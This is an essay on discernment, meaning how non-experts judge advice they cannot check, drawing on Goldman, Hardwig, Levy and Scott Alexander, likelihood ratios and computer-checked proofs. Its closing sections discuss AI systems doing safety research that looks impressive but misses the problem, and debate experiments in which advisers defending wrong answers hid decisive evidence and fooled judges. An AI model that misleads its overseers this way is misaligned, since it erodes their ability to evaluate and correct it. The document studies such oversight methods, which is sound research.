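# Discernment: judging which expert advice to trust when you cannot check the reasoning

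## What discernment is and when it is needed

Discernment is the ability to accept good advice and reject bad advice when one cannot check the reasoning behind it. Philosophers study it within social epistemology, the part of the theory of knowledge that deals with what people learn from one another. Psychologists measure something close to it when they test whether people can tell true news from false. People need discernment because intellectual labour is divided. Nobody has the time or training to work out for themselves whether a drug is safe, a bridge is sound and a contract is binding, so almost everyone relies on other people's judgment, which is sometimes wrong.

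A patient has torn cartilage in the knee. One doctor recommends an operation. Another, equally courteous and apparently as well qualified, recommends three months of exercises and warns that the operation would do no good. The patient cannot read the scan, has not seen the clinical trials and would not know how to weigh them. The patient can rely mostly on non-medical evidence: who the two doctors are, what each stands to gain, what other doctors think and how earlier patients fared.

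People are in the same position with lawyers, mechanics and economists, and now with language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language. Users can ask them questions they would otherwise take to a doctor or a lawyer, and can seldom check how the model arrived at its answer.

### Experts, novices and reputations

An adviser is any person or system whose answer someone is considering, whether or not the adviser knows anything. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. An expert must know more than most people, but must also meet an absolute standard. If nearly everyone is full of errors about a subject, someone who avoids a few of the common ones is still not an expert in it.

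Goldman calls someone a "reputational expert" if many people believe they are an expert, rightly or wrongly. Thomas Grundmann points out in *Experts*, a later handbook chapter, that reputation is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise, because some geniuses go unrecognised and charlatans have the reputation without the competence. Franz Gall claimed to read personality from the shape of the skull, but on Grundmann's account he was never an expert, because nobody can competently judge personality that way.

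The definition's requirement of skill matters too. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend. The friend immediately answers anything Max asks, so Max can form a true belief on almost any mathematical question, but he is still not a mathematician. Grundmann concludes that neither true beliefs nor knowledge is enough to make someone an expert, who must also have evidence and be able to reason from it. This distinction is less important to someone who only wants the answer, because Max is a good person to ask as long as his friend keeps answering.

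Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defines experts by the sustained inquiry they have carried out, not by the truth of their views. He reasons that if experts were defined by being right, nobody, including the experts, could identify them on questions where the truth is still in doubt. Goldman's definition describes what a patient wants, a doctor who is right, but the patient has some hope of finding out whether a doctor meets Hardwig's.

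A novice is someone who cannot settle the question from their own knowledge of the field. Goldman says novices may have opinions, but not enough confidence in them to judge between experts. Whether someone is a novice depends on the question, and highly trained people are novices most of the time. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment from the early 1980s whose report had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Hardwig writes that many coauthors of such an article will not know how their colleagues reached a given number in it.

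### Reasons, and reasons to think there are reasons

Goldman divides an expert's statements into esoteric ones, which belong to the field and which a novice cannot check, and exoteric ones, which a novice can check. For a patient with a knee injury, "The tear is in a part of the cartilage that heals poorly" is esoteric, while "I own a share of this clinic" is exoteric because the patient can verify it with a little digging. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary the novice doesn't know. Others, such as "this operation helps one patient in five", are in plain words but no easier to verify. A statement can also change from esoteric to exoteric over time. In December the patient cannot check a prediction that the knee will bear weight by March, but in March the patient will know whether it was right.

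A layperson cannot check most of the premises in an expert's argument, and the dispute about blind trust starts from this fact. Hardwig describes a layperson who has not done the relevant inquiry, could not do it, cannot assess the resulting evidence and may not even understand it. He argues that this person can still rationally believe the expert by having good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. Denying this, he says, would imply that people's beliefs become less rational as their culture knows more, which he finds absurd.

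Hardwig was much less hopeful about telling who the experts are. Plato raised the same worry when he had Socrates ask whether a layman can tell a doctor from a pretender. Hardwig thought that the right questions would expose a few of the more obvious quacks, but that after that a layman can only ask other experts. If the experts are divided and no ranking of them helps, he thought, the layman must suspend judgement or choose on some basis that is not rational. His only firm conclusion about a patient with conflicting medical opinions was that the patient should not make the diagnosis, even after reading up on the subject. In a 1991 paper he called trust in an expert "at least partially blind".

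Goldman replies by distinguishing two sets of reasons. The expert's own reasons for the conclusion are R, and the novice usually lacks some or all of them. But the novice may have other reasons, R*, for thinking that the expert has good reasons, or even that one expert's reasons are better than a rival's. R* is indirect evidence, meaning evidence that the adviser is likely to be right rather than evidence about the question itself. Hardwig had already granted that a layman can have reasons of this general kind. Goldman adds the claim that a novice can sometimes use them to choose between two experts who disagree, which is what the patient has to do. He does not say that this is easy or always possible, and he calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed".

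Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, set out Miller's earlier defence of Hardwig. Suppose a scientist relies on two colleagues and has exactly the same evidence of trustworthiness about each, but one has solid data and the other has defective data. The scientist gains knowledge only from the first. Since nothing differs on the scientist's side, part of what justifies the belief must lie with somebody else. This may well be right about knowledge, but discernment requires only that R* pick out the better adviser more often than a coin toss would.

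### How much a piece of indirect evidence is worth

A patient who learns that a surgeon has evidence for an operation should revise their estimate of how likely it is to help, and there is a standard way to work out by how much. Hardwig also denied that such indirect evidence bears on the question at all, since the case for the operation is no stronger after the patient learns of it. This is true in one sense, because the results of the clinical trials haven't changed.

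The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a surgeon recommends an operation to 90 of every 100 patients who need it and 60 of every 100 who do not, the likelihood ratio of that recommendation is 90 to 60, or 1.5. If a second surgeon recommends it to 60 of every 100 who need it and 10 of every 100 who do not, the ratio is 6. For a patient who began by thinking the chances were even, a recommendation from the first surgeon raises the probability that the operation is needed to 60%, and one from the second raises it to about 86%. The first surgeon misses fewer of the people who need surgery, but that surgeon's recommendation is weaker evidence because so many patients who do not need the operation also receive it.

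A certificate, a confident manner or a second opinion counts as evidence only to the extent that it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accompanies both equally often, a ratio of 1, it is worthless, however impressive it looks.

### Discernment, trust and doubt

Critical thinking, in the usual sense, means checking whether an argument's premises are true and whether its conclusion follows. Discernment is needed when a novice cannot check these things. In practice the two overlap, and a patient who notices a contradiction in a doctor's advice is doing some of each.

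Trust is different from discernment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes trust, roughly, as an attitude towards someone that leaves one open to betrayal. People can trust a lot or a little, and, as Miller and Freiman note, they can trust a person on one matter and not on another. Discernment is the ability to put trust where it belongs, so it is not the same as a trusting or suspicious temperament.

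In a hypothetical case, three readers each receive the same 100 pieces of advice, 60 good and 40 bad. Reader A accepts 90% of the good advice and 80% of the bad, reader B accepts 50% and 40%, and reader C accepts 80% and 30%.

| Reader | Good advice accepted (of 60) | Bad advice accepted (of 40) | Gap between the two rates | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 32 | 10 points | 62 |
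| B | 30 | 16 | 10 points | 54 |
| C | 48 | 12 | 50 points | 76 |

A and B discern equally well as measured by the gap, and differ only in how willing they are to believe advice. C discerns far better than either. A makes more correct decisions than B only because most of the advice is good. B is so cautious that it does worse than accepting everything, which would give 60 correct decisions with no discernment. If 40 pieces of advice were good and 60 bad, A would get 48 right and B 56.

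Discernment can also be measured with d′ instead of the gap. d′ comes from signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception. By this measure, A is slightly ahead of B (0.44 against 0.25) and C is well ahead of both (1.37). The main lesson is the same with either measure, which is that a count of correct decisions, or of false claims rejected, mixes up the ability to tell good from bad with the readiness to say yes.

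Research on news measures discernment separately from a general lean towards trust or doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. It measured discernment as the average accuracy rating people gave to true news minus the average they gave to false news, and found a large difference, about 1.1 standard deviations. It also found a smaller lean towards doubt, as people underrated true items more than they overrated false ones. So there was more to gain from getting people to accept true items than from making them more suspicious. The size of the effect may not carry over to the patient's problem of judging expert advice, because readers can often judge a headline partly from what they already know.

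The ability to tell true from false and the readiness to believe seem to depend on different things. The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* describes a meta-analysis of 31 American studies in which people with stronger analytical thinking were better at telling true news from false, while familiarity with an item made people more likely to call it true. *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* also separates the two, by including conspiracies that really happened. Someone who dismisses every conspiracy theory would look shrewd on a list of only false ones, but including true ones shows that this person isn't distinguishing between them.

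### Trust in the wrong place

Croce and Marsili (2025) argue in *Misplaced trust in expertise* that many people with false beliefs about science looked for an expert and settled on the wrong one. They think the common explanation for why such beliefs persist, that the public has lost faith in experts, leaves out a large part of what happens. The share of American adults with good or high confidence that scientists work in the public interest was 76% at the start of 2016 and 77% in 2021, though later polling found a decline.

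Some of the people a novice might wrongly trust are fake experts, who lack the competence they advertise. Others are "rogue" experts, who are competent but systematically make claims that the evidence does not support. A third group are experts in one field who make claims about another. Rogue experts are probably the hardest for a novice to spot, because their degrees, posts and past achievements are real.

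Trusting an expert who makes an honest mistake is not a failure of discernment. In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported straight lines on Mars, which were an illusion. His hypothesis was reasonable given the telescopes of the day, so people who believed him were wrong but had not misplaced their trust. Percival Lowell later claimed that the lines were strips of vegetation along irrigation ditches dug by intelligent aliens. Trained astronomers of the time could see that he had no justification for this, so people who believed him had chosen badly. Even a discerning novice will end up with some false beliefs, because the best available experts have some.

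Experiments show that trust in science can mislead people. *Misplaced trust* (O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin, 2021) reports four experiments with 1,991 Americans in all. In the first, participants read an article claiming that a government laboratory had created the "Valza Virus", which does not exist, and had covered this up. One version cited scientists at prominent universities and the other cited activists. Across the experiments, people who trusted science were more likely to believe and pass on the false claims when these came with scientific references. But distrusting science did not protect people from the false claims. Matthew Warren, summarising the study for the British Psychological Society, noted that people with low trust in science tended to believe the stories in either version.

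O'Brien and colleagues also found that reminding people of the value of critical evaluation lowered belief in the false claims, but reminding them of the value of trusting science did not. Because the test articles made false claims, the result cannot show whether the reminder turned readers into C or merely into B. The experiments also don't establish how many false beliefs come from trusting the wrong expert. Croce and Marsili rely on well-chosen cases and on their own experience of how people defend such beliefs. Together, the two papers make it hard to argue that more trust or less trust alone would solve the problem.

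### Where a novice can look

Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use to choose between rival experts. He does not claim that the list is complete, and he thinks the last source may be the best.

- Arguments: a novice who cannot judge the premises may still notice which expert answers the other's objections and which leaves them standing.
- Agreement: other experts may side with one of the two, and their support adds weight if they did not simply copy their opinion from someone already counted.
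- Appraisals by meta-experts: examiners, licensing bodies and others who assess how expert people are may rate one adviser above the other, and a degree or licence is a record of such a rating.
- Interests and biases: an adviser who stands to gain from one answer deserves less credence when giving it.
- Track records: some of an adviser's past answers will have become checkable since, and a novice can count how many were right.

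## Whether a non-expert can recognise an expert

Goldman's five sources of evidence are useful only if a novice is able to judge experts at all. An argument that goes back to Plato concludes that no novice can:

1. To tell a true expert from a pretender, one must judge whether their answers are right.
2. To judge whether the answers are right, one needs the expertise oneself.
3. A novice does not have the expertise.
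4. So a novice cannot tell a true expert from a pretender.

Anyone who accepts the first three lines has to accept the fourth, and the third is true by definition. Rejecting the fourth therefore requires showing either that people can judge an adviser without judging the answers, or that they can judge some answers without being experts.

Paying someone else to choose a doctor doesn't help, because picking doctors well is itself a form of expertise, and plenty of people who lack it will offer the service. The patient now has to tell the good pickers from the bad ones, which is the original problem again, and philosophers call this repetition a regress.

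### Plato's doctor and Louis XV

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Critias defines temperance as a "science of science", the knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates sees why people would want it. Those who had it would attempt only what they understood, leave everything else to people who knew, and so live without error. This is close to the benefit expected of discernment, but Socrates argues that a science of science could not provide it.

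Socrates reasons that we know health through medicine and building through the builder's art. Someone who knew only about knowledge could perhaps tell that a man knew something, but not that what he knew was medicine. To find that out, they would have to judge whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether he treats patients correctly. Critias agrees that only a doctor could do this. So only doctors can recognise doctors, just as craftsmen can usually recognise others in their own craft.

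Critias gives in quickly. He could have objected that patients can judge doctors by their track records, since they can see who recovers. It isn't clear that Plato meant Critias's concession to settle the question. In a doctoral dissertation, Henry (2023) argues that the dialogues in which Socrates questions people contain a procedure for recognising experts, and that Socrates was himself an expert at it.

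In the essay *What Money Cannot Buy*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth starts from a remark by the programmer and investor Paul Graham that people without taste cannot get beautiful products for their company by hiring a great designer, because they won't know which designers are great. Wentworth thinks that, similarly, a startup with no engineer among its founders usually produces bad software because the founders can't tell good engineers from mediocre ones.

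Wentworth's main example is from 1774, when smallpox reached Dorset in England. A farmer there, Benjamin Jesty, had already had cowpox, a mild disease caught from milking infected cows, and dairy farmers knew that it protected against smallpox. Jesty's wife and two children had not had cowpox, so he took them to a farm with an infected cow, scratched their arms and wiped pus from the cow on the scratches. They were mildly ill for a few days, and none of them caught smallpox then or in later outbreaks. Louis XV of France died of smallpox on 10 May that year, despite having a kingdom's wealth and some of Europe's most respected doctors. Wentworth argues that offering a huge reward would not have saved the king, because he could not have told Jesty from the faith healers and snake-oil sellers who would also have come to claim it.

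Becoming an expert oneself doesn't easily solve the problem, because the student has to choose a teacher. Wentworth points out that where people sell snake oil, other people will sell lessons in how to make it. His conclusion is still weaker than Socrates's, because he thinks that some background reading and a look at people's incentives can expose many bad advisers. But he calls the incentive tests "leaky filters" and says that nothing fully replaces trying things out for oneself.

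### Judging the adviser without judging the answer

Goldman argues that a novice can judge an expert without judging the expert's answers. He compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other about a crime. The juror did not see the crime and has no opinion about who committed it, but can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. In another example, someone sits in a parked car with closed eyes while a person nearby describes the passing traffic. If the listener opens their eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded, they have an excellent reason to stop believing the descriptions, even without checking any of them.

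I think these examples refute the claim as a general rule, but they are unusually easy because everyone knows what it takes to see a car. A patient has a much vaguer idea of what it takes to tell whether a knee needs surgery, and so of which facts about a surgeon matter.

### When checking is easier than answering

Non-experts can judge the answers to many questions. For example, most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but someone who has no idea how to find them can check in a minute that 83 times 97 is 8,051. Theoretical computer scientists study this difference, and most conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

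A commenter on *What Money Cannot Buy* describes a test that works even when the checker cannot perceive what is being tested. A colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and someone else claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. Someone who sees the difference will always be right, but a bluffer has to guess and has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row.

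Ten correct answers are 1,024 times as likely from someone who can see the difference as from someone who can't. If only one claimant in a hundred is genuine, a claimant who passes has about a 91% chance of being genuine. About one in a thousand bluffers would pass by luck, so a king with many claimants should ask for twenty rounds, which a bluffer would pass about once in a million attempts.

The test shows that the claimant can tell the balls apart, but not how. The claimant could pass by noticing a scratch on one ball rather than a difference in colour. The colour-blind person also can't learn from the test which ball is red.

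### Proofs that a computer has checked

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. For most of its history, it was a good example of a question whose answers only experts could judge. According to Anthropic, a prize announced in 1908 drew 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, specialists needed two months of intensive checking to find a critical gap, and Wiles needed another year to repair it. The published proof was 129 pages long.

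In September 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checkable proof of the theorem. Its AI model Claude took 11 days to write the proof, which runs to about 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software tests every logical step against fixed rules. Readers can accept the result without following the proof or relying on its author's reputation.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was leading a multi-year effort to produce a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when a stranger emailed him to announce a complete one. He took the sender for a crank, as he recounts in the Xena blog's *FLT* (2026). Given the history of the problem, this was a sensible use of indirect evidence, but it was wrong. When he later compiled the code and ran the check, the proof passed.

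Humans still have to judge whether the computer has proved the right statement. In another post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's theorem that looks correct and that Lean accepts as a meaningful statement. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. A statement that is true but weaker than the one people care about is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. OpenAI published 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code in October 2026, and Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean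 code" could easily have been misled.

For Fermat's theorem this danger is small. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) prints the final statement, which is only a few lines long, and a patient reader who knows school algebra can compare it with the theorem. Asher also used AI agents to compare intermediate steps with the papers they came from, and found that some of the steps were narrower or used different definitions. These differences matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse the steps, but not to someone who only wants to know whether Fermat was right.

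The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. It lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked version that AI agents had produced in 24 days under human direction. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work also revealed a problem in one of the published arguments, and that they proved that part in a different way.

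Here even the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups that fit into no family. When Buzzard wrote on Xena, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. Presumably this is because a mistake in defining one of the groups would leave the real group off the list, so the theorem that the list is complete would be false and could not be proved.

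Some trust in other people remains in both cases. Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness, and few people own a computer that can run the check. Buzzard's ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores. A novice who believes the theorem because of his report still relies on an expert, but for much less than a judgement on 129 pages of number theory. Anyone with a powerful enough computer could check whether his report is right.

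### Why nobody at court could have checked Jesty's method

If Jesty had reached Versailles in the spring of 1774, he could have shown the king only three people who had recovered from a mild illness. Testing Jesty's method would have taken longer than the king had, because the court would have had to give cowpox to some people and not to others, wait until smallpox had reached both groups, and count the cases.

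The royal doctors could not have done any better, because they lacked the same evidence the king did, and Wentworth thinks they would probably have warned him against Jesty. So the story doesn't really show that it takes an expert to recognise one. Given a few years, an official who knew no medicine could have visited the dairies and counted how many milkers caught smallpox after having had cowpox. But the king would have needed to know that this was worth counting, and he could not have learned that by offering a reward.

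| Case | What a novice can check | What stays unchecked | When the result comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coloured balls | Whether the claimant notices a secret swap | Which ball is red | Within minutes |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | That the software accepts the proof, and that its short statement is the right one | Whether the software has a fault | Once the code has compiled |
| Classification of finite simple groups | That the software accepts the proof | Whether 5,600 lines of definitions are right | Once the code has compiled |
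| A new software engineer | Whether the program runs | How costly it will be to maintain and extend | Over several years |
| Cowpox in May 1774 | That three people recovered from a mild illness | Whether they were now immune to smallpox | After later outbreaks |

A novice can check an answer more easily than produce one when they can say in advance what a right answer would look like, when a pretender is unlikely to pass by luck, and when the result arrives before the decision. The test also has to cover what the novice needs to know, which is easy to overlook when a demonstration is persuasive. Someone who opens a company's locks in front of its directors has proved that the locks are bad, but the building's weak point may be a window. Medical advice often fails the conditions on luck and timing, because many patients get better whatever the doctor does and the result arrives only after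 the patient has decided.

### Do general rules for choosing experts work?

Goldman and other philosophers offer general criteria for choosing between experts on questions that a novice cannot test. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that these criteria don't help the people who need them most, who either have no idea whom to trust or already trust the wrong side.

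Levy's title refers to "epistemic trespassing", in which an expert in one field passes judgement on a question in another. A virologist who decides whether a lockdown does more good than harm is trespassing, and her opinion on that deserves little weight. Levy argues that novices who choose between rival experts in a long-running dispute are also trespassing, with even less training. To apply the criteria, they would need to know, for example, how far glaciologists ought to rely on one another's work, which only someone who knows the field can judge. Asking specialists in assessing experts brings back the regress, because if the public can't agree on which experts to trust, it is unlikely to agree on who should assess them.

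Levy accepts that people use the criteria and can gain knowledge by doing so, but he thinks the criteria only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the people those universities appoint. The average viewer of Fox News and the average reader of the *New York Times* both rely on a caption or a short introduction to identify a speaker as an expert, and Levy thinks both are responding rationally. If one ends up with worse beliefs, it is because they started by trusting worse sources, and telling them to check credentials won't change that.

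I find this convincing about disputes in which one side is well funded and trying to look like the experts, but it is too strong as a general conclusion. Suppose that 90% of real experts and 10% of ordinary quacks have a relevant degree. The likelihood ratio of a degree is then 9, which makes it very useful evidence. If an industry recruits spokesmen because they have degrees, 90% of them may have one too, and the ratio falls to 1. Levy's examples, such as the public argument over climate change, are mostly of this second kind because, as he says himself, disputes that the criteria could settle don't tend to last. The disputes still going on are therefore a biased sample, and the criteria may have done a lot of good in disputes people no longer notice.

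In his footnotes, Levy concedes that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, since the novice can build on whatever the rivals agree about. He also agrees there with a reviewer that long-standing patterns of training and citation distinguish real experts from cranks, though not from sophisticated imitators.

His account leaves open where well-placed trust comes from. Some of it can come from answers people can check. Someone who has seen astronomers predict eclipses to the minute has a reason to trust them that doesn't depend on already trusting them. This gives the novice a starting point, though one fairly far removed from questions like the economic effects of a lockdown. For such questions, Levy would rather change the novice's environment than the novice, so that signs of trustworthiness match reliability more closely. He compares this to the trade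 associations and regulations that developed once buyers no longer knew sellers personally.

### Handing AI safety research to AI systems

Wentworth has extended his argument to the proposal that AI systems should do much of the research on making AI safe. The people who commission this research would be in the position of founders who can't program. If they don't already know what good safety research looks like, they may pay for work that looks impressive but misses the problem. An AI system can produce a lot of such work quickly.

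The usual answer is that evaluating research is easier than doing it. The people judging the work would also know something about the subject, and they can set tests much like the one with the coloured balls. For instance, they can secretly plant a fault in some models and see whether a detection method invented by an AI system picks out the right ones. They can ask for computer-checked proofs of mathematical claims. Debates between AI systems in front of a weaker judge might extend what people can check.

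A commenter on *What Money Cannot Buy* suggested a debate method of this sort. Someone replied that it would miss the main difficulty, which was knowing "which questions we should be asking" rather than finding out which expert is right about a checkable fact. The computer-checked proofs support this worry. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's theorem is easy to accept because mathematicians had agreed for centuries on what the theorem says. There is no comparable agreed statement of what it means for an AI system to be safe, and a method that finds every planted fault may still miss faults that arise naturally.

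I think the answer is good for research that comes with a clear test, and there may be a lot of such research. It is much weaker for deciding which tests would show that a system is safe. If people hand that decision to the AI system too, they will have no independent way to tell whether it was made properly.

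## What an argument reveals to someone who cannot check it

If the patient asks, both doctors will give reasons for their advice about the knee. Goldman puts such arguments first on his list of evidence, even though a novice cannot tell whether most of the premises are true. He thinks the patient can still learn something about the doctors from the arguments.

### Two ways to learn from an argument

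Suppose the surgeon says that the tear is in a part of the cartilage with a poor blood supply, that such tears don't heal by themselves, and that the patient therefore needs an operation. A listener who knows that the premises are true and can see how strongly they support the conclusion has what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification for believing it. The patient is unlikely to have this justification. The patient doesn't know whether the premises are true or what objections another specialist would raise, and can't judge how strongly the premises support an operation, which may be what the two doctors disagree about.

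Indirect argumentative justification comes from the way an adviser argues. Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert offers a rebuttal whenever her opponent presents evidence, but her opponent never rebuts hers. A novice in the audience can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but can see that only one expert has answered the other's evidence. Goldman calls this advantage "dialectical superiority" and treats it as a reasonable, though not conclusive, sign that the expert who has it knows more about the question.

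The novice is making an inference to the best explanation, which means reasoning from a fact to whatever would best account for it, as a doctor reasons from a rash to measles. The expert had an answer every time, and the best explanation may be that she has more information or better methods for using it. The novice then infers from her greater expertise that her conclusion is more likely to be true. Either step can fail, since she may have rehearsed her answers, and people who know more are sometimes wrong. Goldman says the sign he has in mind is not mere debating skill, and he regards a quick and smooth delivery as a far weaker sign.

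To use this evidence, the novice has to hear the two sides answer each other. Most people hear only an expert's conclusion or a newspaper's shortened version of the argument. The knee patient saw the doctors separately, so neither has had to answer the other. The patient could arrange an exchange by telling each doctor the other's main objection and noting the reply.

Another sign, according to the philosopher David Matheson, is how well an adviser fits the evidence together. One doctor may explain why the knee hurts on stairs but not on level ground, why it swelled a day after the injury and why rest hasn't helped, while the other talks only about the scan. The patient can't check these explanations, but may reasonably suspect that the doctor who offers them understands the knee better.

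### The side that is not bound by the facts

Suppose a geophysicist debates someone who believes that the Earth is flat. The list of usual evidence for a round Earth is short, so the flat-Earther can prepare a reply to every item. The replies only have to sound plausible to people who know no geophysics. The geophysicist can't prepare in the same way, because there is no limit to the bad arguments for a flat Earth. When she refutes one, her opponent can invent another. She also has to limit herself to replies she believes, and sometimes has to say that she doesn't know. An audience that counts unanswered objections could easily award the debate to the flat-Earther.

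To use invented numbers, suppose that in debates like this one honest experts answer every objection 60 times in 100 and pretenders do so 80 times in 100. A full set of answers then has a likelihood ratio of 60 to 80, or 0.75, and should slightly lower the audience's trust in the side that gave it. If two surgeons were arguing in front of their colleagues, the figures might be 60 and 30, giving a ratio of 2, because a surgeon who made things up would soon be in trouble. Dialectical superiority therefore has no fixed value as evidence, and is good evidence only when something discourages the advisers from giving false answers.

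Matheson's sign has the same weakness. Conspiracy theorists are often very good at fitting facts together, and they like to start from a small anomaly that the official account leaves unexplained, such as the American flag that seems to flutter in a photograph taken on the airless Moon. Someone who is free to invent can make a story fit every detail, while an honest doctor may have to admit that she can't explain one of her patient's symptoms.

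This suggests that the sign is least reliable in public disputes between scientists and cranks, where many people would most like to use it. That is consistent with Goldman, who claimed only that the sign is inconclusive.

### Deciding not to listen

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and finding it obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which he found so convincing that he felt foolish for having believed the book. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him too, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds.

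Alexander stopped believing Velikovsky after reading other cranks. Some argued almost as well as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. For example, one traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, and another to a change in the Earth's orbit. Since all of these arguments had seemed practically proven and some had to be wrong, Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say. If someone shows him a brilliant argument that they are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he agrees that it makes sense but refuses to change his mind.

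He defends this by arguing that if false arguments in a field convince him as often as true ones, the likelihood ratio of "this convinced me" is 1, and he should keep the opinion he had before. A certificate is worthless for the same reason if quacks hold it as often as doctors do. Other novices can use his way of finding this out. A reader who has found four incompatible theories convincing can tell, without knowing the field, that at least three of them are false.

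The policy makes most sense in fields where many people write persuasively for outsiders and those outsiders would never see a mistake exposed. Lay readers also see a selected sample of arguments, since publishers rarely accept dull pseudohistory. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most questions and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks that less educated people, whom almost anyone could out-argue, are right to apply it more widely.

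One drawback is that the policy preserves whatever someone already believes. Alexander falls back on the archaeologists, who are a good default. But he points out that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird, and people there who adopt his policy will keep believing in astrology. This resembles Levy's complaint that the usual criteria only extend trust that people already have.

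Ignoring arguments one cannot check can also harm everyone else. Suppose a reader meets 100 unorthodox theories, all well argued, of which two are true. The reader does much better to ignore them all and miss two truths than to accept them all and acquire 98 false beliefs. But if everyone ignored them, nobody would find the two true ones. Alexander thinks that people who lack this defence are more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists, but also that only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. For example, a doctor at Versailles who dismissed every strange cure for smallpox would have been right about nearly all of them, but would have mistakenly dismissed cowpox too.

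A law student who commented on the essay offers a case where it was right to resist the arguments. In *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. According to the student, almost everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. The only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons, and the student allows that Butler may just have been lucky.

### Testing it with science fiction

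Goldman's hope and Alexander's despair both depend on whether people who can't check an argument are persuaded of true conclusions more often than false ones. AI safety researchers have measured this. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves by having two such systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hypothesized that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The flat-Earth case is more or less a counterexample to this.

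Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories. Because the stories are invented, judges who haven't read one can't know the answer. The debaters can read it and become experts on it. Each debater defends one of two answers, only one of which is correct, so a judge who guesses will be right half the time.

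In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers, supporting each with up to three short quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could search the story. On the half of the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, their accuracy was 68% with the story alone and 73% when they also saw the quotations. Adding the arguments did not improve it further (72%).

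Of the 91 judges who answered a later survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them. They had arrived at Alexander's policy on their own. It doesn't seem to have hurt them, since judges who ignored the arguments were about as accurate as judges who read them.

These writers never replied to each other, so neither side could show dialectical superiority. Later the same year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) reported that adding counter-arguments did not improve accuracy either. The time limit may partly explain this, since it is hard to follow an argument and its rebuttal quickly while also searching a story.

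In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and did not let the judge read the story at all. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debating team. Debaters could show the judge short passages, which the software highlighted to certify that they came from the story. The judge could question both sides and decided when to stop. For comparison, judges also questioned single advisers, who were told to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with one adviser. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

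A single adviser defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistakes judges made with one adviser, the adviser was hiding the decisive passage and the judge failed to draw it out, whereas an opposing adviser could have quoted it.

One detail supports Goldman more directly. Single advisers quoted more of the story per round than pairs of debaters did, yet the judges they advised still did worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent could have refuted it but didn't, so debaters need fewer quotations. If so, this is an example of dialectical superiority in a setting where neither side can forge evidence.

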